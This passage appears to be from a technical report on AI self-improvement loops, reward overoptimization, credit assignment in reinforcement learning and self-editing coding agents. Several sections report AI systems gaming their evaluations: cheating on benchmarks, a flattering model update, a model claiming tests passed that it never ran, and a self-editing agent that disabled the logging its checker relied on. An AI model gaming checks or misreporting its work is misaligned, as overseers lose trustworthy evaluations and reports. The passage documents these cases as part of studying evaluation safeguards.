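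The best-known measurements of this problem come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings are too expensive to collect at every step, so they let a large reward model stand in for the true standard and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then sampled *n* answers to each question, kept the one that a small model scored highest, and looked up what the large model thought of it. As *n* grew, the true reward followed the curve

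true reward = *d*(*a* − *bd*)

where *a* and *b* depend on the reward model, and *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the starting model's usual ones. For best-of-*n* selection, *d*² is approximately ln *n* − 1 + 1/*n*. The curve rises at first, peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b* and then falls, while the score from the small model goes on rising. With the illustrative values *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, it looks like this:

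| Answers to choose from | Distance *d* | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 0.38 |

This is fairly reassuring for a single round of selection, because few developers would sample 10,000 answers to each question. But selection compounds over repeated rounds of training. If a model learns to produce its best-of-16 answers at the first attempt and then goes through another round with the same reward model, the result is equivalent to best-of-256, and five rounds are equivalent to choosing from about a million answers. Real models would learn this imperfectly and so move more slowly, but modest selection in each round can still take a system past the peak, and the measured score would not show when that happened.

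The curve describes reward models, but other evaluators have their own weaknesses. The Darwin Gödel Machine gamed a check on its own behaviour, and agents have cheated on PostTrainBench. Human approval can also mislead, as OpenAI found in 2025 when it withdrew a model update that flattered users. Pu and colleagues describe paired systems in which one set tasks, the other solved them, and the two increasingly agreed on wrong answers. They also cite automated research in which searching for higher reward led to simpler ideas, which improved the average result but not the best one.

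Cheating can make even a careful outside measurement ambiguous. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In 2026 its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the attempts in which the model cheated. A larger sample would not settle the difference, because it comes from a decision about what counts as success. An unattended self-improvement loop would need that decision in advance and a way to detect cheating, because it would select for cheating if cheated attempts counted as passes.

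### Faulty and moving yardsticks

A test can also be wrong without anyone exploiting it. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from real projects, each with tests that decide whether a solution passes. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that reject correct solutions, which amounts to at least 16% of the whole benchmark. The remaining problems probably have fewer faulty tests, because models failed them less often. Leading models had also seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

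Faults like these do not cancel out when two versions are given the same test. A version that has improved at programming may gain nothing on a problem whose tests reject its correct solution, while one that has memorized the expected solution will pass. As models get closer to solving all the other problems, the remaining differences in their scores depend more on the faulty ones.

The grading standard may also change if the system revises or retrains the language model that grades it. Pu and colleagues report that graders can become more permissive without any gain in ability. Suppose an agent answers 60% of questions correctly, and its grader passes all the right answers and a tenth of the wrong ones. The agent scores 64%. If a new version of the grader passes a quarter of the wrong answers, the same agent scores 70%.

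Regrading the old agent's answers with the new grader would reveal this, because they would also score 70%. It would not show which grader is right. To determine that, Pu and colleagues propose giving both graders the same fixed set of candidates and comparing their decisions with a reference that the system cannot change. This protects against leniency only as far as the reference covers the work in question, and for open-ended research the reference would usually have to come from people.

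### Catching what a change breaks

When an agent edits its own harness, the existing safeguard against breaking something else is the test suite that comes with the code. But programmers wrote those tests before anyone expected an agent to rewrite the code. *Small but Mighty* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measures how much such tests miss and introduces TeSearch, a method for generating better ones.

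TeSearch uses a language model to write test suites, then scores each suite by how much of the code it runs and how many planted faults it detects. It keeps the best suites of each size and uses them as examples for the next attempt. Small suites are compared only with other small ones, so the search can end with a suite that is both strong and quick to run.

For the main experiment, GPT-5.4 wrote revisions of eight modules from mini-swe-agent, a small open-source coding agent. Some were meant to preserve the module's behaviour and others to change it in a harmful way, for example by storing a value that ought to be read afresh each time. After two people had checked them, 470 revisions remained. The results for the two sets of tests were:

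| Result | Tests supplied with the code | TeSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour-changing revisions rejected | 25.3% | 59.9% |
| Behaviour-preserving revisions rejected by mistake | 0% | 4.0% |
| Average time per decision | 5.9 seconds | 3.5 seconds |

The largest improvements were in code that reads the model's output or formats what the model sees, where a changed separator or default value can matter. The supplied tests caught 2.6% of the harmful revisions to the module that sends requests to the model, while TeSearch caught 42.1%.

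This is a large gain for a check that calls no model, but TeSearch still lets through 40% of the harmful revisions. About 26% of the revisions that passed TeSearch in this experiment were harmful, compared with 39% of those that passed the supplied tests. The proportion in real use would depend on how often an agent proposes harmful changes, which the experiment did not measure.

Tests of this kind also record what the code does now, so they can reject a repair as readily as a new fault. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) examined tests that language models wrote for code containing planted faults in three scientific and data-analysis libraries. A substantial fraction of the tests required the faulty behaviour. In one case, the fault had reversed a check for a missing component, so a normal call failed. The generated test required the call to fail, so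 the faulty code passed the test and the corrected code did not.

If tests are written from the code, a mistake that passes the acceptance check in an unattended loop could become part of the standard for later versions. One defence is to write the tests from a description of what the code should do. Another is to have a failed test trigger a closer review instead of automatic rejection. Both require a judgement about the code's purpose, which may not be clear from the code.

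### What would be good enough for an unattended loop

The loop must not be able to change its own evaluator. Wu and colleagues state that a certificate issued under the old evaluator cannot authorise a new evaluator. The loop could propose changes to its evaluator, but an independent person or system would have to validate them.

Developers also need to know what share of bad changes the gate accepts. They can estimate this by planting some, including known cheats and faults in parts of the system that the main test does not cover. If the gate rejects all of 300 representative bad changes, they can be 95% confident that it accepts no more than about 1%. TeSearch's 40% is far higher. Even at 1%, the gate would accept around ten of every 1,000 bad changes, so the loop also needs a reliable way to undo them.

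Developers could detect reward hacking with a second set of tasks whose results never reach the loop. If scores on the loop's own test kept rising while scores on the hidden tasks levelled off or fell, the developers would have reason to halt the loop. The hidden tasks must measure the intended ability in a different way, because new questions with the same flaw would reward the same cheat. If the developers halted and adjusted the loop often enough in response to the hidden scores, they would begin to leak information about the hidden tasks into it.

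The hardest requirement to meet is gathering enough evidence. Suppose a loop tests 100 candidates under the Statistical Gödel Machine's risk schedule, with an 80% chance of recognising each one-point gain. If versions disagree on 10% of the questions, the hundredth test alone needs about 28,000 fresh questions, and all 100 tests together need more than two million. A program can generate that many arithmetic problems or time that many short pieces of code, but nobody can supply that many fresh research projects, or even long programming tasks, at a reasonable cost.

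Larger gains take far fewer questions to confirm. Confirming a five-point gain at the hundredth test would take about 1,100. A loop can therefore use fewer questions by combining many small changes and testing them together, as laboratories do when they put several new ideas into a single training run. The combined test can show that the changes help overall, but not which ones were useful and which were harmful.

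## Finding which steps of a long attempt earned the result

Helpful changes also have to be separated from harmful ones within a single attempt at a task. Training has to make the helpful actions more probable, often using only the final result. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Chenchen Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, cites a set-up in which agents working on SWE-bench programming problems averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt.

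### One verdict for thousands of steps

A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, and less when one outcome is much more common than the other. A verdict carries 0.81 bits on average if 25% of attempts succeed, but only 0.08 if 1% do. Identifying one decisive turn among 64 takes six bits, so even a perfect learner would need about eight verdicts at the 25% success rate and 75 at the 1% rate.

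Most reinforcement learning for language models uses a policy gradient. For each action *a* in an attempt, the training program works out which small change to the weights would make that action more probable in the situation *s* where the model took it. It multiplies that change by a number called the advantage, A, and adds up the results:

change in weights ∝ Σₜ ∇ log π(*aₜ* | *sₜ*) × A(*sₜ*, *aₜ*)

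An action's advantage measures how much better it was than the model's average action at that point. Training makes an action more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Nobody knows the true advantages, and training methods differ mainly in how they estimate them.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) uses a crude estimate. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, and a success earns 1 and a failure 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433, which gives

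success: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73

failure: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

Every token of a successful attempt gets +1.73, including those in a pointless detour, while every token of a failed one gets −0.58, including those in a correct diagnosis that a later mistake made useless. *Back to the Definition* (2026) points out that GRPO's estimate fits the textbook definition of advantage if the whole response counts as one action. The problem comes from applying the same number to every part of the response.

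If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. In a short training run reported in *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Haiyue Zhang, 2026), only 7 of 96 groups of eight had mixed results. The model had solved 77 of 128 test tasks before the run, so it apparently almost always succeeded at some training tasks and almost always failed at others. The problem is worst on hard tasks. At a 1% success rate, 92% of groups of eight contain no success at all.

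With enough mixed groups, crude credit identifies the useful steps. Suppose an agent runs the tests before submitting in a quarter of its attempts, and succeeds in 40% of those attempts and 20% of the others, for an overall success rate of 25%. Over many attempts, the tokens that run the tests get an average advantage of (0.40 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +0.35. A habit that makes no difference averages zero, unless it tends to accompany one that does. But in any one attempt the advantage is +1.73 if the attempt succeeds and −0.58 if it fails, so it takes about 43 attempts that include the test run for the standard error to fall to half the average advantage.

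The noise also grows with the length of the attempt. If only one step in a hundred matters, the other 99 still push the weights in random directions, and the total variance is roughly a hundred times that of a single step. Averaging the noise down to the level of a single step takes about a hundred times as many attempts.

### Scoring the steps

A trained reward model can score each step instead of only the result. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained such a model on mathematical solutions whose steps people had labelled. Human labelling is expensive, so later methods automate it. In Math-Shepherd, as Chenchen Zhang describes it, a program samples several continuations from each step and labels the step correct if enough of them reach the right answer. OmegaPRM does this more efficiently with a divide-and-conquer search.

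Scoring each step creates new opportunities for reward hacking. If training rewards the sum of the scores, a wrong solution with many safe steps can earn more than a short correct one. Nine steps at 0.9 and a fatal one at 0.1 add up to 8.2, while a correct solution in five steps at 0.9 gets only 4.5. PURE, a 2025 method, uses the lowest score instead of the sum, so the wrong solution gets 0.1 and the correct one gets 0.9. This removes the incentive to pad solutions with safe steps, but only if the reward model gives the fatal step a low score.

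Agents' steps are harder to label than lines of mathematics, because an action such as opening a file is neither correct nor incorrect in itself. AgentPRM, described in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026), rates an action by how promising it is and how much progress it makes towards the goal. SWE-TRACE scores the steps of coding agents against a rubric. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared SWE-TRACE with plain GRPO on the same 14-billion-parameter model. The model solved 39.1% of SWE-bench Verified after training with the step scores and 36.4% after training without them, but the step scores used 24% more computing. The gain is useful but depends on a learned grader, which can have the same blind spots as any other trained judge.

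### Restarting from the middle

A more direct way to value a step is to restart from that point and see how often the attempt succeeds. This is easy with pure text, because a program can give the model the first part of its own answer and let it continue. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) sampled nine continuations from each step of a mathematical solution. The share that reached the right answer estimates the value at that point, and a step's advantage is the change in value from before it to after it. If three of nine continuations succeed before a step and seven of nine after it, the step's advantage is +0.44, with a standard error of about 0.21.

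Most steps changed nothing. In one example, a single step contained the key insight, and every continuation after it succeeded. GRPO would have given the steps around it the same credit as that step.

PPO, an older training method, estimates these values with a second neural network, the value network. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested it on picking the best of five possible next steps, and for most of the training it did little better than chance. Yet it passed the standard check, explaining 70–90% of the variance in outcomes. A network could do that by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, even if it couldn't identify which steps helped.

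The restarts made each round of training up to two times slower for a 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times slower for a 1.1-billion-parameter one. But the models learned more from each round, so the larger one reached PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time PPO took, and the smaller one in about a third. VinePPO also beat GRPO on both models and both sets of problems.

Restarting an agent partway through an attempt means restoring its files, its running programs and sometimes the state of other people's computers. Li and colleagues do this for coding agents with a method called CRR. It picks up to four decisions in each attempt, favouring those where the model was unsure and those that edited files. For each one, it restores the project, makes the model choose a different action and lets it continue to the end. The decision's advantage is the original result minus the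 alternative's result, so it is always +1, 0 or −1. The other steps keep the advantage that GRPO gives to every step in the attempt.

| Training method | Attempts | H100 GPU-hours | Solved on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 24,000 | 188 | 36.4% |
| GRPO, run for longer | 37,824 | 321 | 36.7% |
| SWE-TRACE step scores | 24,000 | 233 | 39.1% |
| CRR restarts | 24,000 | 321 | 41.7% |

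CRR's five-point lead over the longer GRPO run is impressive because both used the same hardware for the same time, including the time spent on restarts. SWE-bench Verified has many faulty tests, but CRR also led GRPO by nearly five points on two other sets of problems. Adding SWE-TRACE's scores raised the result to 44.9%.

A restart also produces a second attempt, which may be better than the first, so part of the gain could have come from better training examples. To check this, the researchers tested a version of GRPO that used the same restarts only to replace the first attempt when the second did better. With a smaller budget of 48 GPU-hours, that version solved 34.4%, compared with 36.2% for CRR and 33.3% for plain GRPO. Most of CRR's advantage therefore came from using the restarts to assign credit.

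The advantage depends on reliable restarts with low overhead. In a further test with a single random seed, CRR scored 34.8% when the overhead of restoring and replaying doubled and 33.2% when it quadrupled, slightly below GRPO. The training set also contained only tasks that gave consistent results when the researchers ran them three times. In the interactive setting of *ProAct* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model took 3–6 seconds per step, so the researchers let a random player finish the restarted runs instead. This is much faster, but it estimates how good a situation is for a random player, who may miss opportunities that the model would have used.

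Restarts can also fail to show any difference. In *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026), researchers restarted a network-repair agent four times from each of 102 states that preceded an action. It failed all four times in 85 states, succeeded all four times in 16, and had mixed results in one. Four tries are too few to prove that a state is hopeless, since an agent with a 10% chance of success still fails four times in a row about two thirds of the time. Telling such small chances apart would take many more tries, and each try requires rebuilding the network.

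### The model as its own teacher

Self-distillation assigns credit without further attempts. As in Wu and Raghunathan's method for training a judge, one model serves as both student and teacher, and only the teacher receives extra information. That information could be a correct solution or, as *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) describes, test cases or a compiler's error messages. The student writes an answer, the teacher assigns a new probability to each token in the answer, and training moves the student towards those probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) presents an influential version, SDPO.

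For one common form of this training, *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives the advantage of each token as

A(token) = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the model gives a token a probability of 40% before seeing the solution and 80% after, the token's score is +0.69. If the probability instead falls to 2%, the score is −3.0. Every token gets its own score, even when every attempt at the task fails. But the score measures how much seeing the solution changes the token's probability, not how much the token affected the result.

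Style is one reason the two can differ. A model that has seen the answer tends to write differently, and a student trained on this difference may learn the teacher's style more than its ability. *RLCSD* (2026) calls the effect of such training "privilege-induced style drift". In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), the teacher and student sometimes differed more on style tokens than on mathematical ones, so the style tokens dominated the training. The researchers used clipping, which caps the contribution of each candidate token, and this kept a 1.7-billion-parameter model from getting worse.

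*When Clipping Reverses Correction* (2026) and *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) both found that clipping can lower the student's probability for the token with the highest teacher probability. Suppose the student gives a token 10% and the teacher gives it 80%. Training would normally raise the student's probability strongly. Once the token's contribution exceeds the cap, that upward push disappears, but training continues to raise the other tokens' probabilities. Because the probabilities must add up to one, the student's probability for the first token falls.

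In this example, if no other token reaches the cap, an upward push of 0.70 becomes a downward push of 0.02. Most of the harm therefore comes from losing the upward push, not from the small downward push that replaces it. In the second paper, clipping affected about three positions in ten, which may explain why its models drifted late in training. A higher cap might help, as might capping the total at each position instead of each candidate token.

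Some of the style that disappears is useful. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that self-distillation can suppress expressions of uncertainty, such as text questioning the previous step. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) tested the effect of losing these expressions by fine-tuning models on 800 of their own correct solutions, written without them. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a 2024 mathematics competition fell from 13.3% to 6.7%. The drop is only about two problems out of 30, but the other models also got worse.

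Self-distillation can narrow a model's output too. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows that the training favours common answers when the extra information is a sampled solution. The method also needs useful information to give the teacher, and for a problem nobody has solved, that may be only an error message.

### Checking step-level credit against replays

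A training method can raise a model's score without giving credit to the right steps. Haiyue Zhang tested credit assignment directly in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. He took 43 recorded runs by Qwen2.5-7B and chose four turns from each. At each turn, he restored the situation, tried the original action and four alternatives, and had the model continue the task 16 times after each action. The credit for the original action was its success rate minus the average success rate of the alternatives. He then repeated the procedure with new random seeds, for a total of 27,520 continuations.

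The effects measured in the two sets of replays matched fairly well in size, with a correlation of 0.74, but less well in order, with a rank correlation of 0.33. This is probably because a few turns with large effects produced most of the 0.74 correlation, while the rest were too close to zero to rank. Only 3 of the 172 turns had effects clearly different from zero. Among the 150 pairs of turns that came from the same run and were not tied in either set, 103 (69%) were in the same order in both sets, compared with 50% expected by chance.

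Because household tasks have no answer key, these replays were the standard for judging two ways of assigning credit that needed less compute. In the first, a 72-billion-parameter model read the run and marked each turn as good, bad or neutral. Its typical rank correlation with the replays was 0.11, which is small but probably not zero. The second was based on how likely each action looked once the outcome was known, and its correlation of 0.02 was indistinguishable from zero. These comparisons used only three replays per action, a standard so noisy that even excellent credit would look poor. With 16 replays, the correlation for the 72-billion-parameter model was 0.78, but Zhang could calculate it for only 13 of the runs, and the uncertainty interval extended down to zero.

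He also tested whether the credit could help rescue 30 failed runs. He used a score to choose which of the four turns to change, and a first set of replays to choose the best alternative there. In a second set of replays, this raised success by 8.5 points compared with repeating the original action, whether he chose the turn by the hindsight score or by a simple measure of the model's confidence. Changing a randomly chosen turn worked nearly as well. The scores' lead over random choice was 3.3 points, and the data were compatible with anything from a loss of 2.1 points to a gain of 13.3. The scores may therefore have added nothing to the clear benefit of trying several alternatives.

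When step-level credit is noisy, it makes sense to use it selectively. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines it with credit for the whole attempt, and sets the balance at each step based on how low a probability the model assigned to its own response. This adds almost no computation, and it had the highest average success rate among the methods compared on ALFWorld and an online-shopping benchmark.

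### Whether more attempts are enough

Supporters of simple methods can argue that step-level credit is unnecessary. Kazemnejad and colleagues acknowledge that methods without it often perform strongly. The noise averages out over enough attempts, as it does for the habit of running tests, and leading laboratories can afford many.

The computing this solution needs rises steeply with the length of the task. According to Chenchen Zhang, a school mathematics problem takes about 500 tokens, DeepSeek-R1 averages 23,000 on a hard competition problem, and agents' runs routinely reach 100,000 to 500,000 or more. If the noise grows in proportion to length, a task ten times longer would need ten times as many attempts, each using ten times the computing, for a hundred times the computing in total.

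This estimate is probably too pessimistic for a capable model. When the model is almost certain of an action, that action barely affects the policy gradient, so even long stretches of routine work add little noise. The noise depends mainly on the number of uncertain decisions in a task, which may grow more slowly than the number of tokens.

The available evidence still favours better credit assignment. In Li and colleagues' comparison, giving GRPO 58% more attempts raised its score by only 0.3 points, less than the variation between random seeds. The survey also cites agents that failed to learn multi-turn tasks from whole-attempt rewards or began repeating themselves. These models were small by current standards, and a bigger model, or one trained differently, might have kept improving.

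GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was at least 11 hours even on METR's lowest estimate, so the best models can do long tasks. They may learn most of the necessary skills on short tasks, where credit is easier to assign, and combine them on long ones. Training would then rarely have to assign credit across a whole day's work. Skills that appear only in long projects, such as knowing when to abandon an approach, would be the hardest to learn this way.

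### When one attempt takes weeks

AI research has many such decisions, and a single trial can take weeks if it includes training a model. CRR's main experiment updated the weights 4,000 times. If each update had to wait for a two-week research project, the same training would take more than 150 years. A laboratory could update less often and run more projects in parallel, but fitting the experiment's 24,000 attempts into one year would require running more than 900 projects at all times.

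Restarts become time-consuming for the same reason. Estimating the value of 20 decisions in a two-week project by running nine continuations from each would take about 180 weeks of project time, since the average continuation would last a week. Software researchers can at least save their code, data and partly trained models and return to them later.

When nobody can restore the situation before a step, the log is the only evidence of that step's effect, and it may not be enough. Chenchen Zhang gives a simple proof of this, which a research example can illustrate. Suppose an agent changes a training setting in half of its projects, for reasons the log doesn't record, and every project succeeds. Perhaps the projects with the change would have failed without it, and the others would have succeeded either way, so the change helps on average. Or perhaps the projects with the change would have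 succeeded anyway, and the change would have ruined the others, so it harms on average. Both cases produce the same logs, so the logs can't show which is true.

A laboratory can get feedback sooner by splitting a project into parts and testing each one, for example by checking whether the code reproduces a known result or whether an idea works on a small model. Training can then assign credit within each part in hours. Someone still has to decide which small results count as progress, and an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

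People learn from far fewer projects than these methods need, partly by thinking through what went wrong. A language model can also read a log and propose an explanation, using very little compute. The judge in the ALFWorld audit did something similar, with weak results, but it was an older model choosing among three marks on household tasks. A fairer test would ask current models to explain failures in research tasks that take minutes, then replay those tasks enough times to show whether the decisions the models blamed affected the outcome.

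## Agents that edit themselves

An agent that rewrites its own code or prompts needs a way to identify which edits caused a gain, much as training needs a way to identify which actions did. The process is recursive only if the edited agent also makes better edits than the original would have made. A rising task score alone does not establish which edits helped or whether the agent has become better at editing itself.

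### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Zhang and colleagues tested the Darwin Gödel Machine both in full and with parts of its loop removed. They used two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot, which is a set of exercises in several languages. On SWE-bench, the first agent was a frozen Claude 3.5 Sonnet with one tool for running commands and another for editing files, which could only overwrite a whole file.

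The program keeps an archive of every working agent so far. In each round, it picks a parent from the archive with a probability proportional to

weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + working children)

where the score is the share of tasks solved. An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves only 30% but has no children gets 0.12, so the search often tries weaker agents that it has not yet edited.

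OpenAI's o1 model then reads the log of a task that the parent failed, along with the hidden tests for that task. It proposes one general improvement and writes it as a request to a software engineer. The parent carries out the request on its own code, producing a child. The child attempts 10 tasks and, if it can still edit code, another 50. The most promising agents attempt 200 in all. The system discards children that can no longer edit code and adds the rest to the archive, even if they score lower than their parents.

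After 80 rounds on SWE-bench, the best agent solved 50.0% of 200 tasks, up from 20.0%. The best open-source agent that people had designed for the same model solved 51.0% of them. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Its best agent could view selected lines of a file and replace a single passage. It also made several attempts at a task, had a model choose among them, and tried again if its patch was empty or changed only the tests. A separate run raised the score on the full Polyglot benchmark from 14.2% to 30.7%.

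Some of these edits also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the edited one solved 59.5%. The edits from the Polyglot run, which used o3-mini for the tasks, raised the Polyglot scores of two Claude models by only 1.3 and 1.2 points, perhaps because the edits mainly made up for weaknesses in o3-mini.

Much of the improvement procedure never changed. The o1 model diagnosed every failure from a fixed prompt, and a fixed rule chose the parent agents. In Pu and colleagues' notation, the system could revise only part of *U*, the agent that carries out the edits. Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent that gets better at programming should still get better at improving itself, because editing its own code is a programming task. But deciding what to edit requires a different kind of judgement, most of which came from o1 in this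 system.

### Comparison with a fixed improver

In the most relevant control, the starting agent made every edit, so the editor stayed the same while the agents it edited could improve. Two other controls changed how the program chose what to edit.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, before any edits | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
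| Program always edits the highest-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Program keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The fixed improver gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 24. Most of the gain therefore didn't require the improver itself to get better. The remaining 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot are the evidence for recursion. The fixed version also leveled off early, while the full system kept improving.

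The two versions made the same number of edits, but a run with the fixed improver cost about $10,000, less than half as much as a run with the full system. Some of the extra cost probably came from the full system's success, since better agents tended to cost more to run and qualified for longer tests. Even so, the comparison does not show what the fixed improver would have achieved with another $12,000.

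A more direct sign of better editing is that 51.3% of the new agents in the full SWE-bench run could still edit code, compared with 32.5% under the fixed improver. Over 80 rounds, that is about 41 working agents instead of 26, which gave the search more chances to find a good one. But the agents being edited also differed, and some code is easier to change without breaking it. Self-editing alone did not make the edits more reliable, because the version that kept only the latest agent also used self-editing and had the same 32.5% share.

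### An edit that defeated the check

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its context became very long, the model sometimes wrote an imaginary tool call and its result as ordinary text. In one case, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

To detect imitated tool calls, the researchers had the agent's code insert markers whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a call. An agent could score up to 2.0, with the second point depending on whether it used tools in every call to the model. The researchers hid the scoring code from the agents and told them not to change the markers.

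Over 150 rounds, one line of agents reached a score of 1.67 through legitimate changes, such as removing claims about tools that the agent had not used. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after two edits, but it had stopped logging the markers that the checker used to detect invented tool calls. The model could still invent calls, but the checker could no longer detect them. The agent had changed the log that the scoring code read without touching the code itself, so protecting an evaluator also requires protecting its inputs.

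### Which edits caused the gain

If a final agent contains ten edits, each of which can be present or absent, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible versions. Zhang and colleagues estimate that testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs $350, so testing every version would cost about $358,000, or 16 times as much as the whole search.

Removing edits one at a time, which would cost $3,500 for ten tests, is enough only if the edits work independently. Some depend on each other. For example, an edit that makes an agent attempt a task several times is little use without a second edit that chooses among the attempts, and the second has nothing to choose from if there is only one attempt. Suppose the agent solves 40% of tasks with neither edit or only one of them, and 50% with both. Removing either edit lowers the score by ten percentage points, so the two seem to contribute 20 points in total when the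 actual gain is ten, whereas adding either one alone seems to contribute nothing.

One fair solution, the Shapley value, averages an edit's contribution over every order in which the edits could have been added. Here it gives each edit five points. For ten edits that may all interact, calculating it requires results for all 1,024 combinations of edits.

If developers assume that no more than two edits interact at a time, they can use an existing statistical design to estimate the average effect of each of ten edits from only 32 well-chosen versions. Testing each version on 60 tasks would cost $11,200 in total and give each estimate a standard error of about 2.3 points. This could identify an edit worth ten points but would miss many of the smaller ones.

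The search history is a poor substitute for such tests. The score fell below the parent's in rounds 4 and 56 on the way to the best SWE-bench agent, before later edits raised it to a new high. The edits that lowered the score may have made the later ones possible, or the later ones may have succeeded in spite of them.

### Edited agents and simple search at equal cost

An edit can also raise the score by making the agent spend more on each task. If an agent has a 40% chance of solving a task, three independent attempts and a perfect way of choosing among them would raise that chance to 78%. A fair test would therefore give the unedited agent the same budget per task and let it make more attempts.

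*Dalek* (2026) cites a 2026 comparison of automatic harness editing with simple test-time scaling, which means spending more computation on each task. With the same feedback and inference budget, harness editing did not consistently beat test-time scaling, and the edited harnesses showed limited gains on held-out tasks. These results seriously challenge claims of improvement based only on a rising score.

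Reusing test tasks can produce false gains, which is one reason for weak results. *RRSI* (2026) suggests restraining both how the agent proposes edits and how the program selects them. The resulting harnesses did better on held-out tasks in coding, office work and engineering design, and cost less to run, than harnesses from unrestrained editing.

Other evidence suggests that edits can do more than give an agent extra attempts. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave every version of an agent the same budget for each task, covering the model's tokens and the cost of running its code. Their system, AIDE², edits an agent that optimises programs. Over eight days it proposed 99 edits and accepted seven, raising the agent's private test score from 0.703 to 0.778. A commercial agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years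 scored 0.749.

The final agent also matched or beat the commercial one on four outside benchmarks. One of these, weather forecasting, was unlike any task used for selection. But the gains were uneven, and an earlier version did better than the final one on two of the four. Two further runs of AIDE² accepted only two edits and four edits, respectively.

A per-task budget leaves out the cost of searching for edits. That cost can be worth paying because an agent can reuse the edits on later tasks, while extra attempts cost money every time. If a $22,000 search saves $2 on each later task, the savings cover its cost after 11,000 tasks. A company with many similar tasks may therefore benefit from edits that look expensive in a single experiment.

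### Rating an agent by its descendants

A search also has to choose which agents to edit next. Both the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) favour agents with high task scores. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the agent that scores highest on the benchmarks becomes the editor in SICA's loop. One sub-agent studies the archive and proposes an improvement, another implements it, and a separate step verifies the result.

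Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, question the assumption that the best agent at the tasks is the best one to edit. They rate an agent by the pooled results of its clade, a biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants:

rating = tests passed by the whole clade / tests taken by the whole clade

Suppose agent A passes 30 of 60 tests and its descendants pass 60 of 180. A's combined rating is 90/240, or 37.5%. Agent B passes 24 of 60 and its descendants pass 90 of 180, so B's combined rating is 114/240, or 47.5%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually edit B, while a search guided by the agents' own scores would prefer A.

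The program draws a random value for each agent and edits the one with the highest draw, rather than always editing the one with the highest rating. The draws vary more for clades that have taken few tests, which gives little-tested agents a chance of being chosen. The program also decides separately whether to make a new agent or test an existing one again, so it can stop testing a weak child after a few failures.

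Wang and colleagues prove that a program with perfect knowledge of each clade's prospects could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, that finding proofs takes no resources and that every edit takes the same amount. The actual program must estimate those prospects from test results, so the proof does not guarantee that its choices are good.

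To check the ratings, the researchers correlated them with the best score among each agent's descendants. They removed the most closely related results from the pooled rating so that it would not be calculated from the same results it was meant to predict. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction.

| Rating used by | SWE-bench, weighted by number of tests | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted by number of tests | Polyglot, unweighted |
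|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| SICA | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

An agent's current score is a surprisingly poor predictor of how well its descendants will perform, given that they inherit its code. Even a correlation of 0.444 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in their performance. Noise explains some of this, since a score of 50% on 60 tasks has a standard error of more than six percentage points. The pooled rating predicted better throughout, although its lead on SWE-bench is small when all agents are weighted equally.

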